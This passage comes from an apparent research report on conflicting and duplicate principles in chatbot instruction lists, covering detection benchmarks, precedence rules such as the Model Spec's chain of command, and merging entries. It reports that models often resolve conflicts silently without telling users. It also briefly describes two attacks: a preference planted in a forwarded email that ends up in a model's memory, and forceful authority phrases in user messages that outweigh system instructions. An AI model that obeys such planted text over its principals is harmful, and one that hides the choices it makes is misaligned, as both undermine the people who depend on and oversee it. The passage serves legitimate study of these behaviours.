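Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. In *ConInstruct*, annotators rewrote any conflict that was open to interpretation. Their example is an email that must be brief and have 150 to 200 words, which is a contradiction only if 150 words is too long to be brief. Removing these cases makes the scores easier to interpret, but people who write principles for chatbots often use words like "brief", so the scores probably overstate how well a detector would do on their lists.

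SemanticCommit has a third label, "ambiguous", partly because its pilot users wanted to see how serious each conflict was, and partly because of research on whether one sentence contradicts another. In that research, adding a category for complicated cases helped models recognise more of the possible readings. The tool shows clear conflicts in red and ambiguous ones in pink, so the detector can be lenient without making every alert look equally urgent, and users can deal with the red entries first. The model hardly ever used the "ambiguous" label when the prompt defined it too narrowly, and flagged almost everything when the definition was too broad.

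The solver found the ten instructions for the product-launch email impossible to satisfy together. But when Shashank gave the same prompt to a Claude Opus judge, along with three models' emails and a checklist, the judge passed every item and called the instructions satisfiable. It had assumed that the greeting doesn't count as one of the body's sentences, which leaves six and fits the limit. Both readings are defensible, so instead of a verdict, the author needs to be asked whether the greeting counts and shown an example email that is acceptable under only one answer. The author could then settle the question by adding a few words to the length limit, such as "not counting the greeting".

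## Deciding which principle wins a conflict

An author who knows that two principles conflict can decide which one wins. Otherwise, the model chooses again in every reply, usually without mentioning it.

### What models do when nobody has decided

*ConInstruct* also tested this, but with ordinary tasks. It gave six models requests containing one to six planted contradictions. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 replies into four behaviours: carrying out the request without mentioning a conflict, pointing out the conflict and asking what to do, pointing it out and choosing a resolution before carrying on, and refusing for reasons unrelated to the conflict. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 400.

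When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 usually did the same, although it had detected conflicts best when asked directly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it flagged the conflict in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving it openly in 9%. The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. The 32% figure is more relevant to a chatbot, because a single message often triggers just one conflict, as when P2 asked which place to visit.

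These models are now old, as the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from September 2025. Newer results are mixed. Shashank's Claude models usually named the planted conflict when they summarised their work. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) searched the replies of 14 open-weight models for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, they found such phrases in at most 2.9% for any model. This excludes replies in which the model stopped to ask.

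### Which instruction wins by default

Laddha and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a model follows one instruction over another. An instruction in the system message, which holds a chatbot's standing instructions, differs from a user's request in three ways at once. It comes first, it has a different role (the tag that marks the type of message), and its wording often identifies it as a policy. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains a task and up to five conflicting instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five ways to capitalise the same field name. They changed each instruction's position, role or label while keeping its wording fixed. They ran most of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations, and a program scored all of the almost 1.9 million replies.

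Which instruction won depended heavily on whether both were in the same message. When they were, the first instruction won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the same two instructions were in separate messages, the first one's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the second won in 16 of the 26 configurations.

The system role gave much less protection than its purpose suggests. When a policy came first in the system message and a contrary instruction came later, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6 to 17% of the time, and the Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above users' messages, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every configuration followed the policy more often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when the same text came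 in a labelled user message instead. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, which may have contributed to the difference. Using the system message did not reduce compliance in the formatting tasks, which are closer to a chatbot's principles.

Other researchers have also found the system role unreliable. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Control Illusion* and concluded that separating system from user messages doesn't establish a dependable hierarchy, even for simple formatting conflicts. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared conflicts between the two roles with the same conflicts inside one role. Of their eight models, some gave the system message more authority, some showed little sensitivity to it, and some followed it less often than the comparison predicted.

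Little of this applies directly to a principle list with one author. All its entries normally reach the model in one message with one role, so only their position still differs. The evidence on position conflicts. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the first of two conflicting instructions in a message. *ConInstruct* placed a contradictory constraint before or after the original one and found that models were more likely to follow either constraint when it came later. Both studies put the two instructions in one message, as does *PRIME* (Javed, Fatimah and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of incompatible instructions. But *ConInstruct* used older models and embedded its constraints in requests averaging about 140 words, whereas most of Laddha and colleagues' instructions were single lines. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

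An author therefore can't tell from the order alone whether the bot will follow principle 2 or principle 3. Even if the bot followed the earlier principle 80% of the time, one in five travellers who asked the same question would get an answer based on the later one.

### Ranking the principles

The most direct precedence rule is an explicit rank, in which the author numbers the principles by priority and the lower-ranked one gives way. The author can look up the answer in advance, and a complete ranking can settle conflicts of any size. Start with the highest-ranked principle that applies and work down the list. Let *K* be the set of principles kept so far. Keep the next principle *i* if

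*Rᵢ(s)* ∩ ⋂ₖ∈*K* *Rₖ(s)* ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one reply satisfies it together with everything in *K*. Otherwise, principle *i* gives way for this reply.

The ranking works for principles 2 and 3 if principle 3 is higher. The bot then gives one suggestion when the traveller wants a recommendation and ten otherwise. But an author who ranks by importance might well put principle 2 first, because offering plenty of choice is the point of the bot. Principle 3 would then have no effect, since principle 2 applies whenever principle 3 does. Ranking by importance fails on any list where a minor principle is an exception to a major one.

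In the joint conflict, any two of principles 2, 4 and 5 are compatible, so the lowest-ranked of the three gives way:

| Lowest-ranked principle | What the traveller receives |
|---|---|
| 2 (at least ten suggestions) | A few places with reasons, in under 60 words |
| 4 (under 60 words) | Ten places with reasons, in a long reply |
| 5 (a reason for each) | Ten bare place names |

An author who ranks only the conflicting pairs of principles won't find which one ranks lowest. Ranking the compatible pairs too can produce a circular order. For example, an author might rank ten suggestions above brevity because people planning a trip want choice, brevity above reasons because they read the replies on their phones, and reasons above ten suggestions because ten unexplained names are no help. Each judgement is sensible, but together they leave no lowest-ranked principle. The author can resolve this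 by comparing the three replies in the table and choosing one.

Testing the bot on pairs of principles has a similar limit. Laddha and colleagues show that two models can behave identically in every two-way conflict and still choose different winners when three instructions conflict. In their scenarios, any two of the instructions were incompatible. Testing principles 2, 4 and 5 in pairs would reveal even less, because they are compatible in pairs and a competent bot would follow both every time. To see which one it drops, the author has to test all three together.

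Even a complete ranking doesn't determine how far the losing principle should give way. If principle 2 loses, for example, the ranking doesn't determine whether the reply should include four suggestions or one. The author probably wants as many as will fit, but has to state that explicitly.

The model also has to apply the ranking. In one experiment, Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority from 1 to 6 and told the models that the lower number wins. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of the Qwen models. Among the largest model's replies that followed one of the competing instructions, it raised the share that obeyed the ranking from 76% to 95%. The best configuration reached 98.5% on that measure, but only 87% when replies that followed none of the competing instructions counted as failures. On the stricter measure, no configuration kept even two priority levels in order 95%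 of the time. Numbering principles by priority therefore helps somewhat, but is less dependable than removing the conflict from the text.

### Preferring the more specific principle

Treating principle 3 as an exception to principle 2 applies another rule, that the specific principle beats the general one. Lawyers call this *lex specialis* and use it when two statutes conflict. The argument is that someone who writes a rule for a narrow situation has that situation in mind, whereas someone who writes a general rule may not have thought of it. If the general rule won, the narrow one would be pointless. For principles 2 and 3, this rule gives the right answer regardless of which the author wrote first or how important each one is.

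This works only if one principle's condition falls entirely within the other's. Suppose another travel bot has the principles "If asked about food, mention only restaurants" and "If children are travelling, mention an activity for them," and a family asks where to have dinner. Both principles apply, but neither is an exception to the other, because many food questions come from people without children and many families ask about other things.

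Specificity doesn't settle the joint conflict either, because principles 2, 4 and 5 are all unconditional as written. Principle 4 is arguably the most general, since it limits every reply, while the other two concern only replies with suggestions. But letting the more specific principles win would remove the word limit from the replies most likely to run long, which are probably why the author wanted a limit.

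### Preferring the newer principle, and OpenAI's chain of command

A newer principle usually reflects what the user wants now. People who correct a chatbot often expect the correction to replace what they said earlier, and they may not remember the older principle. P2 first wrote a rule about giving ten recommendations and later wrote one about giving a single recommendation, so preferring the newer principle would have given him what he wanted.

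Letting the newer principle win would have worked only because of the order in which he happened to write them. If he had started with "exactly one" and later asked for at least ten suggestions, the newer principle would have overridden the exception, and the bot would have answered "Which one?" with ten places. For principles 2, 4 and 5, assuming that the author wrote them in numerical order, the oldest gives way and the traveller gets a few places with reasons. That is a good reply, though nobody decided that it should win. The rule also needs dates, which the model doesn't have if the list contains only the principles. Once the author sorts the list by topic, its order no longer shows which entry is newer.

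OpenAI's Model Spec is a published example of combining authority with recency. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the "chain of command", which explains which instructions apply and how the model should resolve conflicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

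The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by level. Root rules come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. Below them are system instructions, which also come only from OpenAI, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users, and finally guidelines. When two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level wins. If both are at the same level, the later one wins.

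The 2025 text describes this last rule in two ways. One sentence gives precedence to "a later instruction at the same authority", while a more detailed passage refers to an instruction in a later message. The entries in a principle list are all in the same message, so principle 3 beats principle 2 under the first wording because it comes further down, but the second wording doesn't cover them. Both wordings cover a traveller who asks for ten suggestions and then, two messages later, for only one.

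The Spec also separates defaults by how easily someone can override them. A user has to override a user-level default explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company keeps the set of fixed rules small and makes most of the rest overridable, so that people can steer the model within safety limits.

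An author can borrow this idea by marking principle 2 as a default. The question "Which town would you recommend?" would then override it, and the bot might not need principle 3. In the joint conflict, making the word limit (principle 4) firm and principles 2 and 5 defaults protects the limit, but principles 2 and 5 still have equal priority.

OpenAI doesn't present the Spec as an accurate description of how its models behave. In its own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document and don't measure how often the models resolve conflicts correctly, but they show that a written precedence rule can fail even when the company that wrote it also trains the model.

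### Preferring the safer principle

Some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose one principle is "Ask about allergies before suggesting a restaurant" and another is "Make a suggestion in your first reply". Suggesting a restaurant without asking could make someone ill, whereas asking first only requires one extra message from the traveller. An author who gives safety principles precedence over the others doesn't need to foresee every way they might conflict.

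Most conflicts in a chatbot's list don't involve safety. Neither one recommendation nor ten is dangerous, so the rule doesn't settle the conflict between principles 2 and 3. In the joint conflict, it gives at most a weak reason to relax the word limit. *Remembered as Brief* showed that short answers can leave out critical information. The reason for a suggestion might include a warning about the place, though this hardly matters if the suggestions are for quiet cafés.

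The rule also fails when both principles protect someone. A travel bot might have the principles "Never give medical advice" and "In an emergency, tell the traveller what to do while waiting for help." If someone writes that a companion has collapsed from the heat, keeping quiet, the seemingly cautious choice, could do more harm than answering. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That makes sense for rules that mostly prohibit things, but a travel bot with this default would often fail at its job because it would offer no suggestions.

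### Lists with several authors

So far, the same person has written both the older and the newer principle. When several people edit a list, preferring the newer entry lets whoever edited last overrule the others. Suppose the owner of a travel agency wrote the 60-word limit because customers read the replies on their phones. A colleague who handles complaints then adds "Always explain the cancellation terms in full." The new principle wins, replies get longer, and the owner may not find out why.

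The Model Spec ranks developers above users, so the agency's instructions outrank its customers'. But each instruction takes the level of the message that contains it, so two colleagues who write in the same developer message have equal authority, and the levels can't settle a conflict between them. If the agency wants its owner to outrank the person who handles complaints, it has to say so in the text or enforce it in the software that edits the list.

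If the text of each principle states its priority, an author could make their principle win on a shared list by writing it more forcefully, whether or not the team had agreed to that. Laddha and colleagues report that *Control Illusion* found phrases such as "CEO requires" inside a user's message influenced models more than the system role did.

Another comparison by Laddha and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when two people write principles in the same message. They put two conflicting lines in the system message, one labelled as the operator's policy and the other as the configuration of a code repository. The second line won only 11 to 36% of the time. The lines differed in label as well as position, so order may not fully explain the result. Still, someone who adds a principle at the bottom could easily be wrong to assume that it has replaced an earlier one.

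A better arrangement is to give each author a subject. The complaints handler decides what the bot says about cancellations, and the owner decides length and tone. This resolves conflicts within a subject, but the cancellation example involves two subjects. For such cases, the list needs to record who wrote each principle, and the editing tool should ask the older principle's author before the new one takes effect. This slows editing only when a principle conflicts with someone else's.

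Some saved memories don't come from the user. In *Remembered as Brief*, some models stored a preference that the experimenters had planted in a forwarded email. If the newest entry wins a conflict, the sender of that email can override the user. Under the 2025 Model Spec, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, but a memory that doesn't record its source looks like something the user asked for. Mowshowitz describes several new pages on context in the current version of the Spec, under which the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

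### Asking, and whom to ask

A chatbot that asks the user about a conflict doesn't have to guess what they want. *ConInstruct* rates asking as the best of its four behaviours, because it reveals the conflict and leaves the choice with the user. According to Mowshowitz, the current Model Spec also tells the model to seek clarification as needed.

In *ConInstruct*, the person who received the clarifying question had also written the conflicting constraints. On a travel bot, the traveller often didn't write the principles. A traveller who has never seen principles 2 and 3 can't say which one the author meant to take precedence, but they can say what they want now. If they ask "Can you recommend some quiet towns near Porto?", the bot can reasonably reply "Would you like one pick or a longer list?" But if they ask "Which town would you recommend?", they have already made clear that they want one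 pick, and a question in reply would be irritating.

If the bot asks the traveller what to do every time principles 2, 4 and 5 conflict, it will ask often, because they conflict whenever the traveller wants ideas, which on a travel bot is most of the conversation. The traveller may already have answered four preliminary questions, one per turn, and each request for clarification adds another. Remembering the answer for the rest of the conversation would help, but each new traveller would still have to settle a question that the author should decide.

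Prompting a model to look for conflicts helps it catch them but also makes it ask unnecessary questions. In *ConInstruct*, such a prompt raised the share of replies asking for clarification about real conflicts from 0–7% to 82–96%. But even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the fewest false alarms, questioned 22% of the requests without conflicts while catching 84% of the real conflicts. If a conflict arose in 50 of every 1,000 turns, a bot with those rates would ask 42 useful questions and 209 unnecessary ones. Current models may well do better.

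For a conflict found while someone is writing a principle, one question to the author can replace all of those. The author isn't in the middle of planning a trip and still knows why they want the new principle, which they may forget within a few months. The question can also be concrete, such as "When someone asks for a recommendation, should the bot give one place or ten?" For the joint conflict, the tool can show the author the three replies from the table and let them choose. The bot then needs to ask travellers only about things the author couldn't have known, such as whether a particular traveller wants a single pick or a longer list.

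## Merging duplicates and repairing the list with its author

An author who has decided that one recommendation is better than ten still has to edit the list, because principles 2 and 3 contradict each other. The author can delete a principle, merge two, narrow a condition, split a principle in two, or leave the wording alone. Deletion is the first option to consider because it adds no wording that could cause new problems.

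### From deleting a principle to leaving it alone

The author can delete a principle that another one makes redundant. If the travel bot's list had both a 60-word limit and a 40-word limit, for example, the author could delete the 60-word limit. *CoPrompter* (2024), a tool that turns a prompt's requirements into questions for checking replies, similarly lets its users delete redundant questions.

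Merging replaces two principles with one new sentence. It is useful when each principle contains something the other lacks. *MemRefine* (2026) automates the choice between deleting and merging for the stored memories of AI agents. It goes through pairs of entries in order of similarity, starting with the most similar, and uses a judge model to decide what to do with each pair. Similarity is a riskier guide for principles. The two word limits, for example, are worded almost identically, but it matters a great deal which one is kept.

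The usual way to repair a conflict is to narrow a condition. The author can change principle 2 to "Give at least ten suggestions, unless the traveller wants a single pick", so the model no longer has to infer the exception. Principle 3 needs a matching edit, because "when asked for a recommendation" also covers someone who wants a few quiet towns near Porto. If it becomes "When the traveller wants a single pick, give exactly one", both conditions use the same phrase, and any message should fall under one principle or the other.

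Narrowing one principle is enough to resolve the joint conflict. "Stay under 60 words, except when listing suggestions" makes principles 2, 4 and 5 compatible, but the traveller will get a long reply whenever they want ideas.

Splitting a principle helps when its demands apply to different situations. Principle 9 requires the bot to learn the dates, party size and diet before suggesting anything, but diet hardly matters to someone looking for a beach. The author could keep dates and party size in principle 9 and add a new principle, "Learn the traveller's diet before suggesting a place to eat." Many travellers would then answer one fewer question before the first suggestion.

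Some pairs are best left as they are. A detector might well flag principles 5 and 10 as overlapping because both make the bot fit its suggestions to the people travelling, but each excludes replies that the other accepts. A reply can explain why Porto suits a family without mentioning anything for the children to do, or mention the aquarium without giving a reason for choosing Porto.

### Two merges on the travel bot

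A merge loses nothing if the new principle accepts exactly the replies that the old ones accepted together. When principles *i* and *j* both apply in situation *s*, the merged principle *m* must satisfy

*Rₘ(s)* = *Rᵢ(s)* ∩ *Rⱼ(s)*.

When only one of them applies, *m* must require what that one required and nothing more. When neither applies, it must require nothing.

Principles 6 and 7, "Be warm and informal" and "Use a friendly, relaxed tone", are easy to merge. Both are unconditional, so merging them can't drop a condition, and "Use a warm, informal and relaxed tone" covers both. If the author later wants a more formal bot, they will have only one line to change.

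Principles 1 and 9 look just as easy to merge, into "Before suggesting anything, learn the budget, dates, party size and diet." The merged version no longer requires the bot to ask about the budget when the traveller has already given it, as principle 1 literally does. It might also prevent what happened to P7, whose bot asked only about money after money got its own principle.

The new sentence forbids the same premature suggestions as the old pair, but it may change what the bot does. Because it lists four facts in a row, the model may ask for all of them at once, which breaks principle 8. Nobody has tested this merge, but the classroom bots in *EduWild* asked several questions at once in about a fifth of their conversations. The definition covers only which replies are acceptable, and a merge can leave those unchanged while making a bad reply more likely.

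The author can guard against this by adding "one question per reply" to the merged principle, but that repeats principle 8 and so replaces one overlap with another.

### What a merge can lose

A careless merge of principles 3 and 10 might produce "Give exactly one suggestion, with an activity for the children," which drops both conditions. The bot would then give every user a single suggestion and include a children's activity even for a couple on their honeymoon.

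A merge can also keep a principle's condition but make its demand vague. If the author merges principles 5 and 10 into "Say why each suggestion suits everyone travelling, including any children," a bot can comply by saying "great for families" without mentioning the aquarium. The same mistake is easy to make when resolving conflicts. Merging principles 2 and 3 into "Give an appropriate number of suggestions" would stop any conflict detector from flagging them, but only because it removes both of the conflicting demands.

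*EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to the criteria used to evaluate prompts. Developers describe what a good reply looks like, and a model scores replies against those criteria. A second component reviews the criteria, with separate prompts for refining vague ones, merging those that measure similar things and splitting broad ones. All three prompts instruct the model not to add or remove information. They also instruct it to accept that the criteria may already be fine, because models tend to suggest changes whenever asked.

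One participant, designing a prompt to explain science to young children, accepted a merge of "Child-Friendly Language" and "Child-Friendly Understandability". The second criterion required the judge to decide whether a young child would understand the reply, and also mentioned sentence structure and vocabulary. The merged criterion covers only whether the vocabulary and sentence structure suit a child's comprehension. A reply that used short, simple words to explain an idea too hard for any five-year-old would arguably pass the merged criterion but fail the second original one.

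Another participant accepted a split of "Engagingness" into "Simplicity" and "Creativity". Despite the instruction not to add information, the "Creativity" criterion calls for elements such as analogies or stories, which were not in the original.

The study's 12 participants accepted at least one suggestion from only 31.3% of the automatic reviews, but by the end they had used suggestions to revise 78.6% of their criteria. They rated these criteria as clearer than the ones they wrote without assistance. The criteria may well have been clearer, but participants might also give a tidier sentence a higher rating without noticing that it had lost a requirement.

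Larger rewrites lose more information. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that maintained an agent's notes on household tasks such as cleaning, heating and cooling objects. In one update, the model replaced 50 entries with a single ten-step procedure that covered every kind of task. Heating and cooling now differed only in sub-steps, and the conditions and failure cases disappeared. The agent still did better with these notes than with none, but most of the benefit was gone.

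*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this "context collapse" and attributes it to having a model rewrite everything at once. It also describes a tendency towards short, generic wording. In earlier work on prompts for software testing, repeated optimisation kept producing instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which are too generic to help with any project.

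Models lose some kinds of instruction more often than others when they condense text. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a model extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions, and a judge model checked which ones remained in the summary that replaced the earlier conversation. The summaries kept 93.8% of feature requests but dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions, which put something off limits. A second judge model found more losses overall, but feature requests were still lost least often. Merging two sentences alters much less text than summarizing a long conversation, but an author who lets a model do the merging should still check first whether it kept the words "unless", "only" and "except".

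### Checking a merge before accepting it

The author can test a merge with a few invented replies. For each original principle, the author writes one situation in which it applies and one reply that breaks it, then checks whether the merged principle also forbids that reply. For principle 10, the situation is a family asking for ideas, and the reply recommends Porto as "great for families". The blurred merge of principles 5 and 10 allows this reply, so it has lost a requirement of principle 10. The author also needs a situation in which a conditional principle doesn't apply, such as the couple on honeymoon, to check whether the merge adds a requirement that the original principles didn't have.

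A judge model can do part of this work. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses one to screen merges of an agent's memories. In three separate prompts, the judge checks whether every fact survives, checks whether the merged entry can still answer future questions, and searches for omissions and contradictions. At least 60% of the verdicts must be that the merge is lossless, or all of them if one of the entries has often proved useful. The merged text must also be at least 10% shorter than the originals. The system archives the originals so that it can undo the merge.

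In an independent audit of 100 accepted merges, Anand and colleagues found no losses, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3%. But the store shrank by only 1.42%, so the method avoided losses by merging very little. That would be a poor result for someone short of space. An author with ten principles can be equally strict about accepting merges, because they mostly want a list that is easier to understand.

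The same researchers found that deletion was much more dangerous. When they removed entries that seemed to be of little use, between 64% and 84% of the audited operations destroyed evidence that a later question required. An entry can go unused for a long time and then become essential. For example, on a bot whose users mostly travel alone, an author might delete Principle 10 after a quiet month and then need it during the school holidays.

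Even a merge that loses nothing needs to be tested on the chatbot, because models are sensitive to wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) measured how often models produced an exact count when equivalent instructions were worded differently. One version using "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a plain positive instruction, while another "avoid" version did nearly as well as the positive one. In a comparison across nine models, a longer positive version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target of the instruction towards the end of the sentence lowered it by 18.2.

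Merged principles tend to have both of those features, because they are longer than either original and one of the two demands has to come second. The author should therefore generate replies to the same conversations with the old and new wording and compare how often the bot meets each original demand. The neighbouring principles are worth checking too. One developer whom Kim and colleagues interviewed had tried improving a prompt one criterion at a time, and found that each fix made the prompt fail criteria already dealt with.

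### People who want to keep their duplicates

All this assumes that the author wants the duplicates gone. Trust Mediator, a tool presented in 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, helps people write principles and alerts them when two principles overlap. The author can act on an alert or dismiss it. In a study of the tool with 12 participants, those who had its assistance wrote an average of 4.8 principles, and those who worked without it wrote an average of 3.8.

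The assisted lists contained more duplicates. One of the unassisted lists contained a direct contradiction. Length may explain some of the extra duplicates, since five principles form ten pairs and four form only six. Another possible reason is that suggestions are easy to accept without checking what is already on the list.

The study rates each list with a coherence score that weights redundancy at 0.3 and contradiction at 0.7. It seems right to count contradictions more heavily, because a bot can obey two duplicate principles but not two contradictory ones. The weights matter more than usual here because the two groups erred in opposite directions. More weight on redundancy would favour the people who worked alone, and more on contradiction would favour those with assistance.

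The unassisted group had a mean score of 17.50 and a standard deviation of 6.12. Six lists would produce exactly those figures if five of them scored 20 and one scored 5:

mean = (5 × 20 + 5) ÷ 6 = 17.50

standard deviation = √[(5 × 2.5² + 12.5²) ÷ 5] ≈ 6.12.

This is an inference from the summary figures, but it fits the single contradiction well. If it is correct, all the variation in that group came from one person's list. The paper's text and tables also give different effect sizes. The comparison includes too few people to establish whether assistance makes lists more coherent.

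Participants dismissed most of the overlap alerts, and some defended the overlap as reinforcement. On this view, principles 6 and 7 both ask for the same tone because the author cares about it, and asking twice makes the bot more likely to get it right.

### Whether repetition reinforces a principle

*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) is the closest test of this defence. Seven models answered 300 multiple-choice medical questions under an instruction to work through eight headings in order, from the facts of the case to a final answer. The instruction could appear in the system message, just before the question, just after it, or in any combination of these places. A program checked the replies for all eight steps, and 90.22% passed with one copy of the instruction, compared with 93.17% with two.

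Repetition helped by about three replies in a hundred, but a third copy added nothing. Lavrenko compared 30 pairs of replies in which the program had recorded an improvement, without knowing which was which, and saw no difference in 20 of them.

Repeating the instruction made the models more likely to complete its steps, but also slightly more likely to break one of its prohibitions. The instruction told the models not to choose an answer before the third heading. The share of replies that did so anyway rose from 1.52% with one copy of the instruction to 2.30% with two and 3.12% with three.

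The position of the copies mattered as much as their number. The best arrangement had one copy in the system message and another after the question, and 94.52% of its replies passed. Duplicates in a principle list normally both come before the traveller's message. The closest arrangement in the experiment had copies in the system message and just before the question, and it scored 91.52%. A single copy just before the question scored higher, at 92.57%, so the result offers little support for keeping both principles 6 and 7.

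Other evidence applies less directly to a list of rules. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repeating an entire prompt often made answers more accurate, but accuracy is a different measure from obeying a rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that when a long conversation was condensed, users' side constraints were more likely to survive if the user had repeated them. This is a good reason to repeat a wish in conversation, but it matters less for a principle list that the software adds to the prompt at every turn.

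None of these experiments placed two paraphrases of one rule in the same list. An author could run that test by comparing replies with and without principle 7. If the true difference were three points, as in Lavrenko's experiment, the author would need well over a thousand replies with each version to detect it reliably.

The gain from keeping duplicates is uncertain, but the disadvantage is clear. Someone can change one copy and leave the other as it was. Suppose the travel agency takes on business clients and somebody changes principle 6 to "Be warm but formal." Principle 7 still requires a relaxed tone, so two principles that were harmless duplicates now conflict. The person who edited principle 6 may never have noticed principle 7. The "one question per reply" that protected the merger of principles 1 and 9 has the same weakness. If the author later relaxes principle 8 to allow two questions,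 the merged principle will still allow only one.

Vaithilingam and colleagues warn that unresolved conflicts can cascade as people make further changes. Such a cascade could start at any of the 13 overlaps Mason found in Claude Code's system prompt. Duplicates also make it harder to tell which principle caused a reply.

If an author wants to repeat a principle to reinforce it, the software could store it once and insert it into the prompt twice, so that any edit changes both copies. Without that feature, the author could add a note beside principle 7 that it deliberately repeats principle 6, so that whoever edits one knows about the other.

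### Editing a list with SemanticCommit and with ChatGPT Canvas

A model can make the edits quickly. Vaithilingam and colleagues tested how much of this work people wanted to hand over. Their 12 participants each used SemanticCommit for one list and ChatGPT Canvas for another. Canvas shows a document beside the chat, and the user can ask ChatGPT to rewrite a selected passage or the whole text. The two lists, each with 30 items, were a design document for a game set on Mars and an AI's memories of a student's finances. Participants added three new pieces of information to each list, one at a time, and could edit whatever conflicted with them.

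SemanticCommit users can begin with "Check for Conflicts", which highlights the entries that a change might affect, or "Make Change", which also proposes rewrites. Six of the twelve participants always began with "Check for Conflicts", and five of those six then worked through the entries individually. Five others always began with "Make Change". Four participants dismissed the false alerts first to concentrate on the real ones.

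With Canvas, most participants asked for changes to the whole document. In 18 cases, involving ten people, Canvas found no conflict. That is half of the 36 additions participants made with Canvas, if each case was a separate addition. In nine of the 18, the participant accepted the result without checking further. Canvas also changed too much on eight occasions, replacing or heavily rewriting the document, and the researchers had participants restore an earlier version.

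People took more part in the editing with SemanticCommit than with Canvas. They individually triggered an average of 4 edits per task, compared with 0.65 in Canvas, and took longer, at 5 minutes 41 seconds compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds. They didn't report a significantly higher workload, which surprised the researchers, although 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Nine of the 12 said SemanticCommit gave them more control.

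More edits don't necessarily make a better list. The researchers counted an addition as failed only if the participant ran out of time, and they didn't measure whether an assistant would behave better with the edited lists. The models behind both tools are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably miss fewer conflicts. But even with better detection, people might keep trusting the tool when it finds no conflicts. With SemanticCommit, five participants skipped parts of the list that the tool hadn't highlighted, even though eight of the 12 had said they wouldn't trust an AI's changes without verifying them.

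An author repairing the travel bot may decide to withdraw a new principle after seeing that it affects six others. This is easy if the check comes before any rewriting, because the list is still intact. If the model has already rewritten all six, the author has to work out what they used to require.

Some changes are so broad that it's better to start with a question than a list of alerts. When a user moves the Mars game to Venus, SemanticCommit first prompts the user to clarify whether only the name should change, or also the sandstorms and the history of the first settlers. Turning the travel bot into a service for business travellers would call for the same kind of question. If the author replies that clients sometimes bring their families, principle 10 stays as it is.

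## Measuring adherence as the list grows

Even when no principles on a list conflict, the bot may overlook some that it could easily follow together. An author can measure how often this happens with two rates. A principle's adherence rate is the share of replies that follow it, out of those to which it applies. The list's all-followed rate is the share of replies that follow every principle that applies.

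The two can be far apart. Suppose that a bot follows each of *n* principles with probability 0.97, and that its failures are independent, so that breaking one principle makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. Then

all-followed rate = 0.97ⁿ,

which is 74% for 10 principles, 30% for 40 and 9% for 80. Here *n* counts only the principles that apply to a given reply. By this calculation, a list of 80 principles of which ten apply at any one time does as well as a list of ten.

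Neither rate measures how much a failure matters. An all-followed rate of 30% is tolerable if the usual failure is a reply a few words over the limit, but not if the bot keeps suggesting restaurants without asking about allergies.

### What happens to a rule when others join it

The calculation assumes that a principle's adherence rate stays the same however many other principles are on the list. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. Each task stayed the same while the number of rules rose from one to ten. The rules, such as a number of bullet points, a minimum length or no commas, were compatible, and programs could check them. The table shows four of the ten models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The table's two predictions are the average adherence rates raised to the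 tenth power.

| Model | Adherence to one rule alone | Adherence to each of ten rules | All ten, predicted from rates alone | All ten, predicted from rates in company | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

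Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully for six models, using each rule's own rate to predict how often a model would follow all the rules. Multiplying the rates measured when each rule was given alone produced predictions that were far too high, missing the true rate by an average of 21 percentage points with five rules and 34 with ten. Multiplying the rates measured when the rules were given together missed it by an average of 4 and 2 points. In this test, failures were close to independent, and the predictions from rates measured alone were too high because interference had lowered the individual rates.

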